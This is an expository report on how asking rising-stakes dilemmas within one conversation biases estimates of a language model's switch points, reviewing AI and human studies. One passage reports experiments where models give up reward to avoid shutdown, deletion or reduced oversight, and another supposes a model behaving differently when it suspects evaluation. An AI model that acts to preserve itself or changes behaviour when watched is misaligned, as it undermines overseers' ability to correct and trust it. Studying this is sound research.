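# Carryover Effects When Rising-Stakes Questions Share One Language Model Conversation

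## How rising stakes are put to a language model

Researchers estimate how a language model weighs one value against another by giving it the same hard choice several times, with more at stake each time. Suppose a user has told an AI assistant something in confidence, and keeping it secret will cost a third person money. Researchers might ask whether the model would break the confidence to prevent a loss of $100, then $1,000, then $10,000, and so on up to $10 million. The model would probably keep the secret when the loss is small and reveal it at some larger amount. The amount at which its answer changes gives a rough estimate, in dollars, of how much it values keeping the confidence.

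These six questions form a *stakes series*, one dilemma asked at several levels of a single quantity, such as money or lives, with all else fixed. A model *holds* when it keeps the value it prefers at low stakes, here the confidence, and *yields* when it gives that value up for the other, here by disclosing. Models usually answer with some randomness, so a model may hold in one run at $10,000 and yield in the next, and a researcher learns little from a single answer per level. The researcher needs the *response curve*, which plots the probability of yielding against the stakes level. The *switch point* is the level at which the model yields half the time.

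Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe where the randomness comes from. At each step a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then draws one token at random, favouring the high scores. If the answer is a single token, the odds of yielding against holding are

P(yield) / P(hold) = exp((u_yield − u_hold) / τ)

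where u is the logit of each answer and τ, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. The two answers are equally likely exactly when their logits are equal, whatever the temperature. So for one-token answers the temperature changes how steep the response curve is and leaves the switch point where it was. (A model that reasons in writing before it answers is a different matter, because the randomness then gets into the reasoning too.) Researchers can read the logits of open models directly. With closed models they have to ask the same question many times and count.

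From the counts, a researcher usually fits a logistic curve:

P(yield at level x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β0 + β1·x)))

Setting the left side to one half gives x = −β0/β1, where β0 is the intercept and β1 is the slope. For money, a sensible choice for x is the power of ten, so that $100 is 2 and $10 million is 7. With invented values of β0 = −9 and β1 = 2, the switch point is 4.5, or about $31,600, and the model yields 27 percent of the time at $10,000 and 73 percent at $100,000. Halving both coefficients leaves the switch point unchanged, but the model now yields about 8 percent of the time at $100, where before it almost never did. The switch point alone therefore doesn't show how gradually the model's answers change as the stakes rise.

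### Three ways to ask

The researcher still has to decide how to deliver the six questions. One option is a *fresh query*, a question sent with no earlier questions or answers in the context (all the text the model processes when it produces an answer). Some papers call this stateless querying. For the $10,000 question, the model receives only the dilemma with $10,000 in it, perhaps preceded by standing instructions (the system prompt).

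In a *shared conversation*, each new question goes to the model together with the earlier questions and answers. When the model answers at $10,000, its context already holds the $100 and $1,000 questions and its answers to both. Answering the earlier questions changes nothing inside the model. It can draw on those answers only because the chat software sends the earlier text again with every new message. Some services store the transcript on their own servers so that the user's program need not resend it, but the earlier text still enters the context.

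*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), an experiment on yes/no opinion questions, gives the model a system prompt, a first question labelled as the user's turn, a one-word answer, and then a second question. A chat template, a fixed format that marks whose turn is whose, joins these pieces into one text. The experimenter wrote the one-word answer, but the template labels it as the model's turn.

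*AI Psychometrics* (2026) provides a notation for asking questions in one shared conversation, though it was written for personality-style questionnaires with no stakes involved. Every question and its answer go into a history H, and the next answer is the most probable one given the new question and H. In a rising-stakes series, asking each question in a fresh conversation measures P(yield | question), while asking them all in one conversation measures P(yield | question, H), where H grows by one question and one answer at each level. The two probabilities are not guaranteed to be equal.

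The remaining option is to print the whole list in one prompt and ask for six answers in one reply. The $10 million question is then already in the context when the model answers at $100, which never happens in a conversation that starts at the lowest stakes and asks one question at a time. The answers are still not independent of one another, because the model writes its reply token by token, and its answers at $100 and $1,000 are in the context when it answers at $10,000.

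### Price lists and staircases

Printing the whole list is an old method in economics, called a *multiple price list*. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, explain it with the best-known example, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury used in 2002 to measure people's attitudes to risk. Each of its ten rows offers a safe lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the better prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. The safe lottery has the higher expected payoff in the first four rows, by $1.17 in the first and $0.16 in the fourth, and the risky one has the higher expected payoff in the rest. Someone who cares only about expected payoff switches to the risky lottery after row four, and a cautious person switches later. Between 56 and 81 percent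 of Holt and Laury's human subjects, depending on the condition, were cautious in this sense. Writing the six amounts in the confidence dilemma under one another turns it into a price list, though Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that the order and range of such a list influence people's answers.

The *staircase procedure* comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. In a hearing test, the examiner makes the tone fainter each time the patient hears it and louder each time the patient misses it, and the volume soon hovers around the faintest tone the patient can detect. In the confidence dilemma, the amount goes up a level when the model holds and down a level when it yields. For example, the model might hold at $1,000, hold at $10,000, yield at $100,000, hold at $10,000 and yield at $100,000, which places the switch point between the last two amounts. Most questions in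 a staircase fall near the switch point, whereas many in a fixed list fall at amounts where the answer was never in doubt. A script can run the staircase without a conversation by keeping track of the answers and sending every question as a fresh query. If the staircase runs inside one conversation, the amounts themselves become a record of the earlier answers.

### A pain game from 2024

Much of the recent work on switch points in language models goes back to *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024). They were interested in tests for sentience and borrowed the idea from animal research, where experimenters have measured, for instance, how strong a shock a hermit crab will take before it abandons a good shell. The nine models they tested are all old now, so the specific results are out of date, but researchers still use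 the design as a template.

The model plays a one-round game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its stated goal is to maximise points, but picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain" of a given intensity. In this report, holding means taking the three points, and yielding means giving up points to avoid the pain. Keeling and colleagues described the pain on a numerical scale with ten levels, from 1 to 10, and on a verbal scale with eight, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version of the prompt 50 times at temperature 1, fitted a logistic regression, and computed the switch point as −β0/β1. They do not explicitly state that every run began with an empty context, but each prompt is self-contained and nothing in the procedure links one run to the next.

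With no pain attached, all nine models took the three points in all 50 runs. The table, based on the raw counts, shows where the majority of answers changed once pain was added.

| Model | Numerical pain scale | Verbal pain scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | switches between 2 and 3 | switches between "mild" and "moderate" |
| GPT-4o | switches between 2 and 3 | yields from the lowest level |
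| Command R+ | switches between 5 and 6 | switches between "intense" and "very intense", then back at "excruciating" |
| GPT-4o mini | yields from the lowest level | yields throughout |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | yield throughout | yield throughout |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mostly yields throughout | mostly yields throughout |
| Llama 3.1 405B | mostly holds, even at 10 | holds throughout |

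On the numerical scale, three of the nine models switched, and on the verbal scale, two did. A companion experiment attached pleasure to option 2 instead, and GPT-4o, Command R+ and GPT-4o mini switched on at least one scale. Across both experiments, four models switched at least once.

A stakes series can fail when a model's responses change too little or too abruptly across the scale. Llama 3.1 405B responded to the numbers, giving up points in about a third of runs at levels 9 and 10 and in none at levels 1 to 5. But its curve never reached one half, so the formula −β0/β1 gives a value beyond the end of the scale. On the verbal scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points in no runs up to "mild", in 82 percent of runs at "moderate", and in all runs above that. This change was so abrupt that the best-fitting slope is infinite and no regression coefficient exists. The raw counts show where the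 switch occurs, but there is no curve to compare with another model's.

Command R+ went back to taking the points at "excruciating", and Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 38 of 50 runs at "extremely intense" pain but in only 4 at "excruciating". (Refusals counted as yields.) Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models did not register the intended order of the words. Later researchers have begun to test beforehand whether a model recognizes the order. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses ladders of seven steps and had GPT-5.5 compare every pair of steps in both orders, which took 42 questions per ladder. It kept a ladder only if at least 95 percent of the answers followed the intended order, and 23 of the 146 ladders failed. Dollar amounts avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them.

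### Later versions, and the question they leave open

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) comes closest to a replication, but it is small. It tested the same pain prompts on one open model, Gemma-2-9B-it, with 50 samples per level, before studying the model's internal computations. The model almost always avoided the painful option, at every intensity on both scales. It therefore responded to pain but had no switch point, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 two years earlier.

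Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced the pain with things that might matter to an AI system: less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown, deletion and, as a reward, free time. They tested each at eleven intensities from 0 to 10, with 50 runs each. They say they used single-turn calls so that conversation history could not bias the answers. Of 48 model-scenario pairs, they count 15 with a switch point inside the range, though their table of coefficients lists 16. For deletion, the fitted switch point was 4.14 for GPT-5, 4.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.1, which gave up points at any threat above zero.

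These numbers may be unreliable. In nearly half of the 48 pairings, including GPT-5 on deletion, the share of answers moved up and down irregularly as the intensity rose. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so fitting one gives a single switch point even when a model has several or none.

The experiment most similar to the confidence dilemma is *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), which asked six models, acting as a user's assistant, whether to accept money in return for a wait, a walk, hunger or pain. The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000 on a logarithmic scale, and the switch point, computed as Keeling's team had done, was taken as the model's price. For an hour's wait, Gemini 2.0 Flash's price was €0.20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was €11.09. Rewriting the request in the first person cut GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek V3's from €1.82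 to €4.41. Some models also turned down offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 while accepting the amounts around them. Every level in the confidence dilemma is a power of ten, so a careful experimenter would add some less round figures.

If rewording one question can halve a price, several earlier questions and answers might well move it too. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios. They found that irrelevant features of a menu, such as an option's position, changed the strength of a model's preference much more than its direction, and affected its actual choices only when it was close to indifferent. A switch point is the point of indifference, so these features can move it. On the invented curve from earlier, with a slope of 2 and a switch point near $31,600, anything in the context that shifts the gap between the two logits by one unit moves the switch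 point to $10,000 or $100,000.

Keeling's team and the researchers who followed them asked the model each question in a separate conversation. Their designs don't test whether the same model would give the same switch point if all the questions came in one conversation.

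## What counts as a carryover effect

Suppose a model gets the $10,000 question as a fresh query, many times over, and breaks the confidence in half of the runs. In a shared conversation, where it has already kept the secret at $100 and at $1,000, it breaks the confidence at $10,000 in only 31 percent of runs. The drop of 19 points is a *carryover effect*, a change in the answer at one stakes level that comes from earlier questions or answers in the same context. With H again standing for the history,

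carryover at level x = P(yield | question at x, H) − P(yield | question at x)

The earlier answers in this example were holds, and they made another hold more likely. Carryover that pulls an answer towards earlier answers is called *assimilation*. If the earlier holds had made the model more willing to disclose, the carryover would have been *contrast*.

The subtraction compares answers to the same question at the same stakes, so the effect of the stakes cancels out. A researcher who runs only rising conversations can't do the subtraction. The $10 million question always comes sixth, so if the model yields there, the reason could be the $10 million or the five questions before it. Every question also has to state the whole dilemma, because a follow-up such as "What if it were ten times as much?" makes no sense at the start of a new conversation.

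Earlier questions also lengthen the context before the new question, which could change the answer whatever those questions were about. To measure this, a researcher can replace the $100 and $1,000 questions with two unrelated ones of the same length, such as questions about spelling, and then ask about $10,000. Any shift the spelling questions cause has nothing to do with the dilemma, so the researcher should subtract it from the total.

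Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, show why such a control is needed, although their experiment involved no stakes. They generated 100 conversations with each of eight small open models and used probes, which measure a model's internal activations, to track states such as wellbeing. They then asked the model to rate the state, for instance how happy it was. At the start of its answer, the probe reading typically differed by 3.1 standard deviations from its value after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the model's last response also moved the reading by 3.1 standard deviations, so the shift can't be attributed specifically to asking about feelings. They left each question out of the conversation that followed, so they didn't measure whether the shift would have carried over to later answers.

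Sampling noise also makes yield rates differ somewhat between two batches of the same fresh query. With 50 runs per batch, the number Keeling's team used, and a yield rate near one half, the difference between two batches has a standard error of 10 points, so chance alone could easily produce the 19-point drop in the example. A researcher needs about 100 runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size.

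### A model with one extra term

A small addition to the logistic curve is enough to show what carryover does to a switch point:

logit P(yield) = a + b·x + c·y

The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and x is the power of ten of the stakes, as before. The intercept a and the slope b are the β0 and β1 of the previous section. The new variable y is +1 if the model yielded on the previous question, −1 if it held, and 0 if there was no previous question. The coefficient c measures the strength of the pull. A positive c means assimilation and a negative c means contrast.

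This model is deliberately crude. It includes only the effect of the most recent answer, so anchoring to the first stakes level, for instance, would need a different term. The equation also doesn't explain why one answer would affect the next.

For a fresh query y is 0, so the switch point is x₀ = −a/b. In rising order, a model that reaches the neighbourhood of its switch point has held so far, which makes y equal to −1. Setting the logit to zero gives

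a + b·x − c = 0, so x = x₀ + c/b

In falling order, the questions start at $10 million and the model has yielded so far, so y is +1 and the switch point is x₀ − c/b. Assimilation therefore makes the model change its answer later in both rising and falling order.

With the invented values a = −8, b = 2 and c = 0.8, the fresh switch point is 4, or $10,000. Because the scale is in powers of ten, a c/b of 0.4 moves the switch point by a factor of about 2.5, up to about $25,000 in rising order and down to about $4,000 in falling order. A difference between the switch points in rising and falling order is called *hysteresis*, a term from physics, where the magnetisation of a piece of iron depends on whether the field around it has been growing or shrinking.

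The switch point shifts by c/b, so the same pull c has a larger effect when the response curve is shallow. Doubling the slope b to 4 moves the two switch points closer together, to about $16,000 and $6,300. Two models could therefore differ widely in hysteresis simply because one model's answers change more gradually with the stakes.

The formula also assumes that the model has given the same answer at every earlier level. But in a few rising runs the model yields early, which makes it more likely to yield at the next level. If we account for every possible history of answers across the six levels, the model yields in 33 percent of rising runs at $10,000 and in 83 percent at $100,000. This puts the halfway point near $20,000, compared with about $5,000 in falling order. A researcher who pools all the runs would therefore see a fourfold gap between the orders, rather than the sixfold gap the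 formula gives.

### When averaging the two orders works

Running the questions in both orders and averaging the two results cancels the carryover exactly in the model, because x₀ + c/b and x₀ − c/b average to x₀. This works only on the logarithmic scale. The average of 4.4 and 3.6 is 4, which corresponds to the correct answer of $10,000, whereas the ordinary average of $25,000 and $4,000 is $14,500.

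It also works only if a yield pulls as hard as a hold. Let c_h be the pull after holding and c_y the pull after yielding. The midpoint is then

x₀ + (c_h − c_y) / 2b

With c_h at 0.8 and c_y at 0.2, the switch points are $25,000 and $7,900, and the midpoint is about $14,000. We have no reason to expect equal pulls, since keeping a secret and breaking it are different kinds of act, and a model may be more likely to repeat one than the other.

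The worst case is a history that shifts the model's answers in the same direction whatever it answered before. For example, a run of near-identical questions might lead the model to treat the conversation as a possible evaluation and be more careful about confidences. If that adds the same 0.8 in favour of holding in both orders, both switch points are $25,000. The two orders agree, so there is no hysteresis, but the average is wrong by a factor of 2.5. Agreement between rising and falling order therefore doesn't prove that carryover is absent, which requires a comparison with fresh queries.

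For repeated runs of one dilemma in one wording, it is reasonable to estimate c directly by adding the previous answer to the regression. This method goes wrong when the data combine several wordings. If one wording produces more yielding at every level, a yield on one question will predict a yield on the next, even when no answer influences another. The estimate of c would then be positive only because the wordings differ.

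### The first-yield artefact

The way a researcher scores the runs can also make hysteresis appear or disappear. A natural shortcut is to go up the series until the model first yields, and record that level. When answers are noisy, this biases the result towards the start of the series. A stray yield at any level below the switch point ends the run at once, whereas a stray hold equally far above it matters only if the run gets that far.

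We can compute the size of the bias for the confidence dilemma, again with a = −8 and b = 2 but no carryover. The fresh yield rates at the six levels are 1.8, 11.9, 50, 88.1, 98.2 and 99.8 percent. In rising order, 13.5 percent of runs first yield at $100 or $1,000, 43 percent at $10,000 and 38 percent at $100,000, while 5 percent reach $1 million without having yielded. The switch must lie between the last hold and the first yield, so we estimate it as the midpoint of the two on the logarithmic scale. These estimates average 3.83, or $6,800, below the true switch point of $10,000. (Recording the yielding level instead gives an average of $21,500, because the coarse spacing adds half a step and hides the bias.) In falling order, where the run stops at the first hold, the midpoint method gives $15,000.

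Spacing the levels more closely makes the bias worse because it adds more opportunities for a stray answer. The table shows the first-change estimate for the original six levels and for eleven levels spaced half a power of ten apart, with and without carryover. The correct fresh value is $10,000 in every row.

| Levels | Carryover | Rising order | Falling order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | $6,800 | $15,000 |
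| 6 | c = 0.8 | $15,800 | $6,100 |
| 11 | none | $4,100 | $25,400 |
| 11 | c = 0.8 | $9,600 | $10,300 |

With eleven levels and no carryover, the two estimates are almost the same as in the earlier example of assimilation, but swapped between the two orders, so a researcher would wrongly report strong contrast. With eleven levels and real assimilation, the artefact and the carryover nearly cancel, and the researcher would report that order makes no difference.

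To keep a single stray answer from deciding the result, the experimenter can continue asking after the first yield, record the answer at every level, and fit the curve to all of them. This takes more queries, and in a shared conversation the later answers still depend on the earlier exchanges.

### How economists met the same problem

The best-documented argument about order and stakes concerns human subjects. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) tested whether people become more cautious when more money is at stake. A little over 200 people filled in their ten-row price list several times, with the payoffs in a fixed order. Most started with real payoffs of a few dollars, went on to hypothetical payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as large, then played for those large payoffs in real money, and finished with the small payoffs again. Before playing for the large real payoffs,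 they had to give up their first-round winnings so that the money would not affect their choices, and everyone agreed to do so.

Holt and Laury measured caution by the total number of safe choices out of ten. They didn't use the first switch to the risky lottery because 28 of 212 people in the first round went back to the safe lottery after choosing the risky one. Someone who cares only about expected payoff makes four safe choices, whatever the scale of the payoffs.

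| Size of large payoffs | Small, real | Large, hypothetical | Large, real | Small, real, again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

With payoffs 20 times as large, 84 of 150 people made more safe choices than they had with small payoffs, and 20 made fewer. With payoffs 90 times as large, six of the 18 people took the risky lottery only in the last row, where they were certain to win $346.50 rather than $9. Holt and Laury concluded that people become sharply more cautious as real stakes rise, and that raising hypothetical stakes has little effect.

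They had considered order to some extent. In a footnote, they raised the possibility that the hypothetical round biased the real one after it, and said that sessions with only one of the two large-payoff rounds showed no such bias. But everyone who played for large sums had already played for small ones. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also called *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that the extra caution could therefore come from the larger payoffs, from having done the task before, or from both. Harrison and colleagues also did not accept the return to small payoffs as a sufficient check, because people might have repeated their first answers out of a sense of obligation or a preference for consistency.

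Harrison and colleagues then ran the missing condition. Of 178 people at the University of South Carolina, 123 did the list with small payoffs and then with payoffs ten times as large, and 55 saw only the large payoffs. The researchers estimated a standard coefficient of risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who cares only about expected payoff and higher for more cautious people. It was 0.37 for the small payoffs, 0.57 for the large payoffs alone, and 0.74 for the large payoffs after the small ones. The stakes accounted for 0.20 of the rise from 0.37 to 0.74, and the order for the other 0.17. Both effects were statistically significant. Researchers using the original design would have attributed the whole rise to the stakes.

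This is contrast, as the term is used here. At larger stakes, people who had already chosen at small stakes departed further from the small-stakes choices than people who had not, which made the stakes appear to matter more than they did. Assimilation would have made the stakes appear to matter less than they did.

Holt and Laury accepted the objection in a 2005 reply with the same main title, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, and collected new data from 216 students at the University of Virginia. One group of 48 did the list at the original payoffs and then at 20 times those payoffs. Four other groups each did it once, at one scale, with real or hypothetical money.

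| Group | Original payoffs | 20 times the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Real money, both scales in order (48 people) | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Real money, one scale each (48 and 48) | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Hypothetical money, one scale each (36 and 36) | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Real stakes raised the number of safe choices by exactly one, with or without an earlier round. At the higher payoffs, people who had done an earlier round made 0.4 more safe choices than those who had not. The evidence on whether this difference was more than chance was mixed, with p-values of 0.18 in one test and 0.09 in another.

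The first column of the table is a reason for caution about that 0.4. Both real-money groups faced the original payoffs with no earlier round to carry over from, yet they also differed by 0.4. Harrison's team found a gap of the same size, 6.4 safe choices against 6.0, though they adjusted for the make-up of their groups. Together, the two experiments make an order effect in people plausible but don't settle how large it is. The evidence for an effect of real stakes is stronger. That effect persisted in both experiments, and a later study, *Measuring Risk Aversion Model Independently*, also found it on Holt and Laury's list after checking for order effects.

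We can infer little about language models from the sizes of these effects, because the models' stakes are nearly always hypothetical, but we can use the same experimental design. Economists needed separate groups of people because nobody can forget a list after filling it in, and those groups also differed from each other in other ways. With a language model, a researcher can ask the same model the same question with and without the earlier conversation.

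### *The Staircase of Ethics*

*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the language model experiment that came closest to making this comparison. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 moral dilemmas, each a story in five escalating steps with two possible actions per step, and the researchers kept 3,302 after filtering them by hand. They gave these to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which are now old.

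The experiment compared three ways of presenting the steps. With no context, the model sees one step alone. With accumulated context (termed "causal context"), it sees the current step plus all earlier steps and its own choices in them. With full context, it sees all five steps at once. These correspond closely to a fresh query, a shared conversation and a price list, except that the accumulated version gives the history as a written account inside a single prompt and tells the model to consider all the previous steps. The experiment therefore shows how a model answers when told to use its history, which may differ from how it would answer without that instruction.

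Wu and colleagues prefer accumulated context and use it for their main results. They argue that people's moral judgments depend on the path that led to them, which a test that isolates each decision misses. Accumulated context, in their view, shows how one decision depends on another, how values drift as the stakes rise, and how a model's way of resolving conflicts develops. They say that isolated steps produce quick judgments centred on care that don't cohere across the story, while showing all five steps at once tends to make a model stick to a single principle, such as utilitarianism.

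This amounts to studying carryover itself, which is sensible for someone who wants to know how a model behaves as a situation gets worse over a long conversation. But carryover is a measurement error if the goal is to find out how much money a confidence is worth to the model.

The main text describes the differences between the three presentations only in words. An appendix to the published version reports the share of choices that agree between two presentations for three of the nine models.

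| Model | Accumulated and none | Accumulated and full | Full and none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 66.1% | 87.6% | 64.9% |
| Mistral | 59.6% | 90.4% | 59.2% |
| LLaMA | 59.6% | 88.9% | 59.9% |

Removing the conversation history changed about 40 percent of Mistral's and LLaMA's answers. On a two-way choice, two sets of random answers would differ about 50 percent of the time, so this would be a very large carryover effect if all of it were carryover.

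Some of the disagreement is probably not a carryover effect. The appendix has no baseline for noise. If a model picks the first of two actions with probability p, two independent runs of the same prompt agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 82 percent when p is 0.9 and 58 percent when p is 0.7. Without a repeat of the isolated condition, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models' ordinary randomness.

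The first step raises another doubt. It has no history even under accumulated context, so the two presentations should give nearly the same answer there. If the figures pool all five steps and the first step always agreed, then agreement on the other four averaged only 49.5 percent for Mistral and LLaMA, which would mean the answers with a history had no relation to those without one. If many first-step answers disagreed too, noise or some difference between the prompts must have caused those disagreements.

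Missing facts may also contribute to such low agreement. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model needs money and finds a wallet full of cash, which it can keep or try to return. A stranger then demands the wallet and promises to return it. Next, a distressed person claims to be the owner and says the cash was for a child's medical treatment, but the name on the ID doesn't match. That person then threatens violence, and at the last step a police officer arrives and orders the model to hand over the wallet. A model given only the last step lacks the details about the medical treatment and the mismatched ID, as well as its own earlier answers, so it is answering a different question. The high agreement between accumulated and full context fits this explanation, because both include the story so far. It also fits carryover, because both let the model draw on its earlier answers.

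The story also continues the same way whatever the model chose, so a question can contradict the model's earlier answers in the conversation. Step 3 begins with the model tracking down the owner, even if the model gave the wallet to the stranger at step 2. Step 4 begins "You refuse to hand over the wallet", even if the model has just handed it over.

The five steps also don't form a stakes series, because no single quantity rises while everything else stays fixed. The wallet story starts as a conflict between honesty and need and ends as one between trusting the police and handling things alone. Wu and colleagues deliberately built in such changes by instructing GPT-4o to vary social roles, power dynamics or cultural context in the middle steps and to add urgency or a crisis at the end. They also had three models label the value behind each action. In one example, the final labels are fairness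 against care for the first three steps, then liberty against care, then authority against liberty. Because the values change across the steps, no series of choices counts as keeping the same position throughout, and there is no switch point.

This affects their main finding, that the models' preferences shift as the dilemmas progress. On a scale from −0.5 to +0.5, for example, Gemini's preference for fairness rose from +0.026 at the first step to +0.182 at the last. The shift could come from the earlier steps and answers, or it could arise because fairness was being compared with different values by then. In a smaller check in the published appendix, Wu and colleagues compared three-, five- and seven-step versions of the dilemmas on 100 samples. GPT-4o's score for loyalty at the first step, before there was any history, was −0.020 in the three-step version and −0.223 in the five-step version.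 The material alone can therefore change a score by more than Gemini's whole shift on fairness.

Two more conditions would make the comparison much more informative. One would run the isolated steps a second time to measure how much the answers vary between identical runs. The other would present each step with a summary of the story so far but without the model's earlier choices. This would separate the effect of the facts missing from the isolated steps from the effect of the model's own answers.

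## Anchoring to the first stakes level

The model in the previous section included only the effect of the latest answer, but the first amount could also matter. *Anchoring* is carryover in which the first stakes level shown becomes the reference for judging later ones, whatever the language model answered at that first level. Suppose one conversation about the secret opens at $1 and another at $100. The language model keeps the secret both times, and both conversations then go straight to $10,000. The earlier answers are identical, so if the language model discloses more often in one conversation than in the other, the first amount must be responsible.

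The first amount can also carry information. If the first question involves a $1 loss, the model might infer that people in this user's situation normally deal in small sums, which would make $10,000 exceptional. This is a legitimate inference rather than a bias. Telling the model that a script picked the first amount at random should remove it, but anchoring in the strict sense should remain.

Anchoring, as defined here, could work in either direction. After a first stake of $1, a loss of $10,000 may look enormous and make the model yield sooner, or it may look like another minor sum and make the model yield later. In the human studies below, people's valuations mostly move towards the first number, which corresponds to yielding sooner after a low start.

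### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked what was the most they would pay for each. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

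Another of their experiments is closer to a stakes series. Students heard an unpleasant noise through headphones. The researchers asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for roughly 50% more overall. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the answers were consistent with each other but their overall level depended on an arbitrary starting price. The size of the effect is in doubt, since Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

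Economists who use surveys to value public goods have the same worry under the name of *starting-point bias*. They might ask whether a household would pay $50 for a cleaner lake, and then ask about $100 after a yes or $25 after a no. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, proposed that the first price B shifts the value W that the person had in mind, so that the second answer depends on

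W′ = (1 − γ)·W + γ·B

where γ is 0 for someone who ignores the first price and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. They found signs of such a shift in a survey about water quality at a lake in Iowa, and allowing for it reduced the precision that the second question had seemed to add.

The formula also applies to the confidence dilemma if we express both the switch point and the first amount in powers of ten. Suppose the switch point is 4, or $10,000, as before, and γ is 0.3, an invented value. A conversation that opens at $100 then has a switch point of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, or about $2,500. One that opens at $1 has a switch point of 2.8, or about $630. In both, the probability of yielding rises smoothly with the stakes after the first question, and the slope is the same. A researcher who looked at only one of these conversations would see a clear switch point and couldn't tell from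 the answers that it depends on the opening amount. A smooth series in which the model never goes back to holding after it yields therefore shows only that the answers are orderly within that conversation, not that the switch point is stable.

In a rising series, this anchoring works against the assimilation described earlier. Starting at $100 lowers the switch point to 3.4, while the pull of earlier holds, with c = 0.8 and b = 2, raises it by 0.4. The result is 3.8, or about $6,300, which looks like only a small carryover effect. In falling order from $10 million, anchoring raises the switch point to 4.9 and the earlier yields lower it to 4.5, or about $31,600. The two orders differ fivefold, and the falling order gives the higher switch point, as if the model showed pure contrast. A researcher can't determine from hysteresis alone how much anchoring and how much assimilation produced it.

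Earlier exposure to the levels can also make people's answers less dependent on context. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had 68 students choose between a cheaper backpack and a more comfortable one. Pictures in the corners of the page showed either dollar bills, meant to draw attention to price, or clouds, meant to draw attention to comfort. Half the students first read a list of the forms each feature could take, for example that padding ranges from half an inch upwards. The list didn't reveal which backpack had which feature. Without the list, 46.7 percent chose the cheaper backpack when they saw dollar bills and 11.1 percent when they saw clouds. With the list, 7.1 percent chose it when they saw dollar bills. Carlson and Bond think that people form likes and dislikes as they read the list, and that these make the later choice less sensitive to irrelevant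 cues. They report that, in further studies, reading such a list also reduced the effects of framing and of adding an inferior option.

Another possible explanation for the backpack result is that the list persuaded people to choose comfort, since it mentioned that thick padding stops the contents from jabbing the wearer and that exposed stitches can chafe. Once hardly anyone wants the cheaper backpack, a picture can have little further effect. Still, the study suggests a variation on the stakes series, in which the researcher tells the model before the first question that the amounts will run from $100 to $10 million. If that made the starting amount matter less, as Carlson and Bond's theory would predict, it would be an easy improvement, though it would also make it obvious that more questions are coming.

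### Bias in titration

Psychologists have long used *choice titration*, a relative of the staircase, to find out what an animal considers a fair trade. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (Steele-Feldman and Anderson, 2013) shows that the procedure can give the wrong answer even when the animal has no bias.

A pigeon in a choice experiment has two keys. The standard key always gives 5 units of food after 10 seconds, and the adjusting key gives the same amount after a delay that changes. Each block starts with a few trials in which only one key works, so that the bird experiences both, and ends with two free choices. If the bird picks the adjusting key both times, the experimenter lengthens that key's delay. If it picks the standard key both times, the experimenter shortens the adjusting key's delay, and if it picks each once, the delay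 stays the same. The experimenter takes the average delay over the last part of the experiment as the point at which the bird is indifferent. Since both keys give the same amount of food, this average should be 10 seconds.

Steele-Feldman and Anderson build their simulated bird from three parts. A utility function values a reward at amount / (1 + α × delay). A memory keeps a running estimate û for each key and updates it after each reward u by the rule

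new û = û + m·(u − û)

where m, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. A choice rule then picks the key with the higher estimate more often, but not always.

The adjusting delay therefore wanders at random but tends to return to 10 seconds, more strongly from below than from above. With α = 1, a reward after 10 seconds is worth 5/11, or 0.45. A reward after 5 seconds is worth 0.83, or 0.38 more, while a reward after 15 seconds is worth 0.31, or only 0.14 less. The bird therefore notices a delay that is too short more reliably than one that is too long by the same amount, so the delay spends more time above 10 seconds than below it, and its average is too high. The delay also can't fall below zero but can grow without limit, which adds to the bias.

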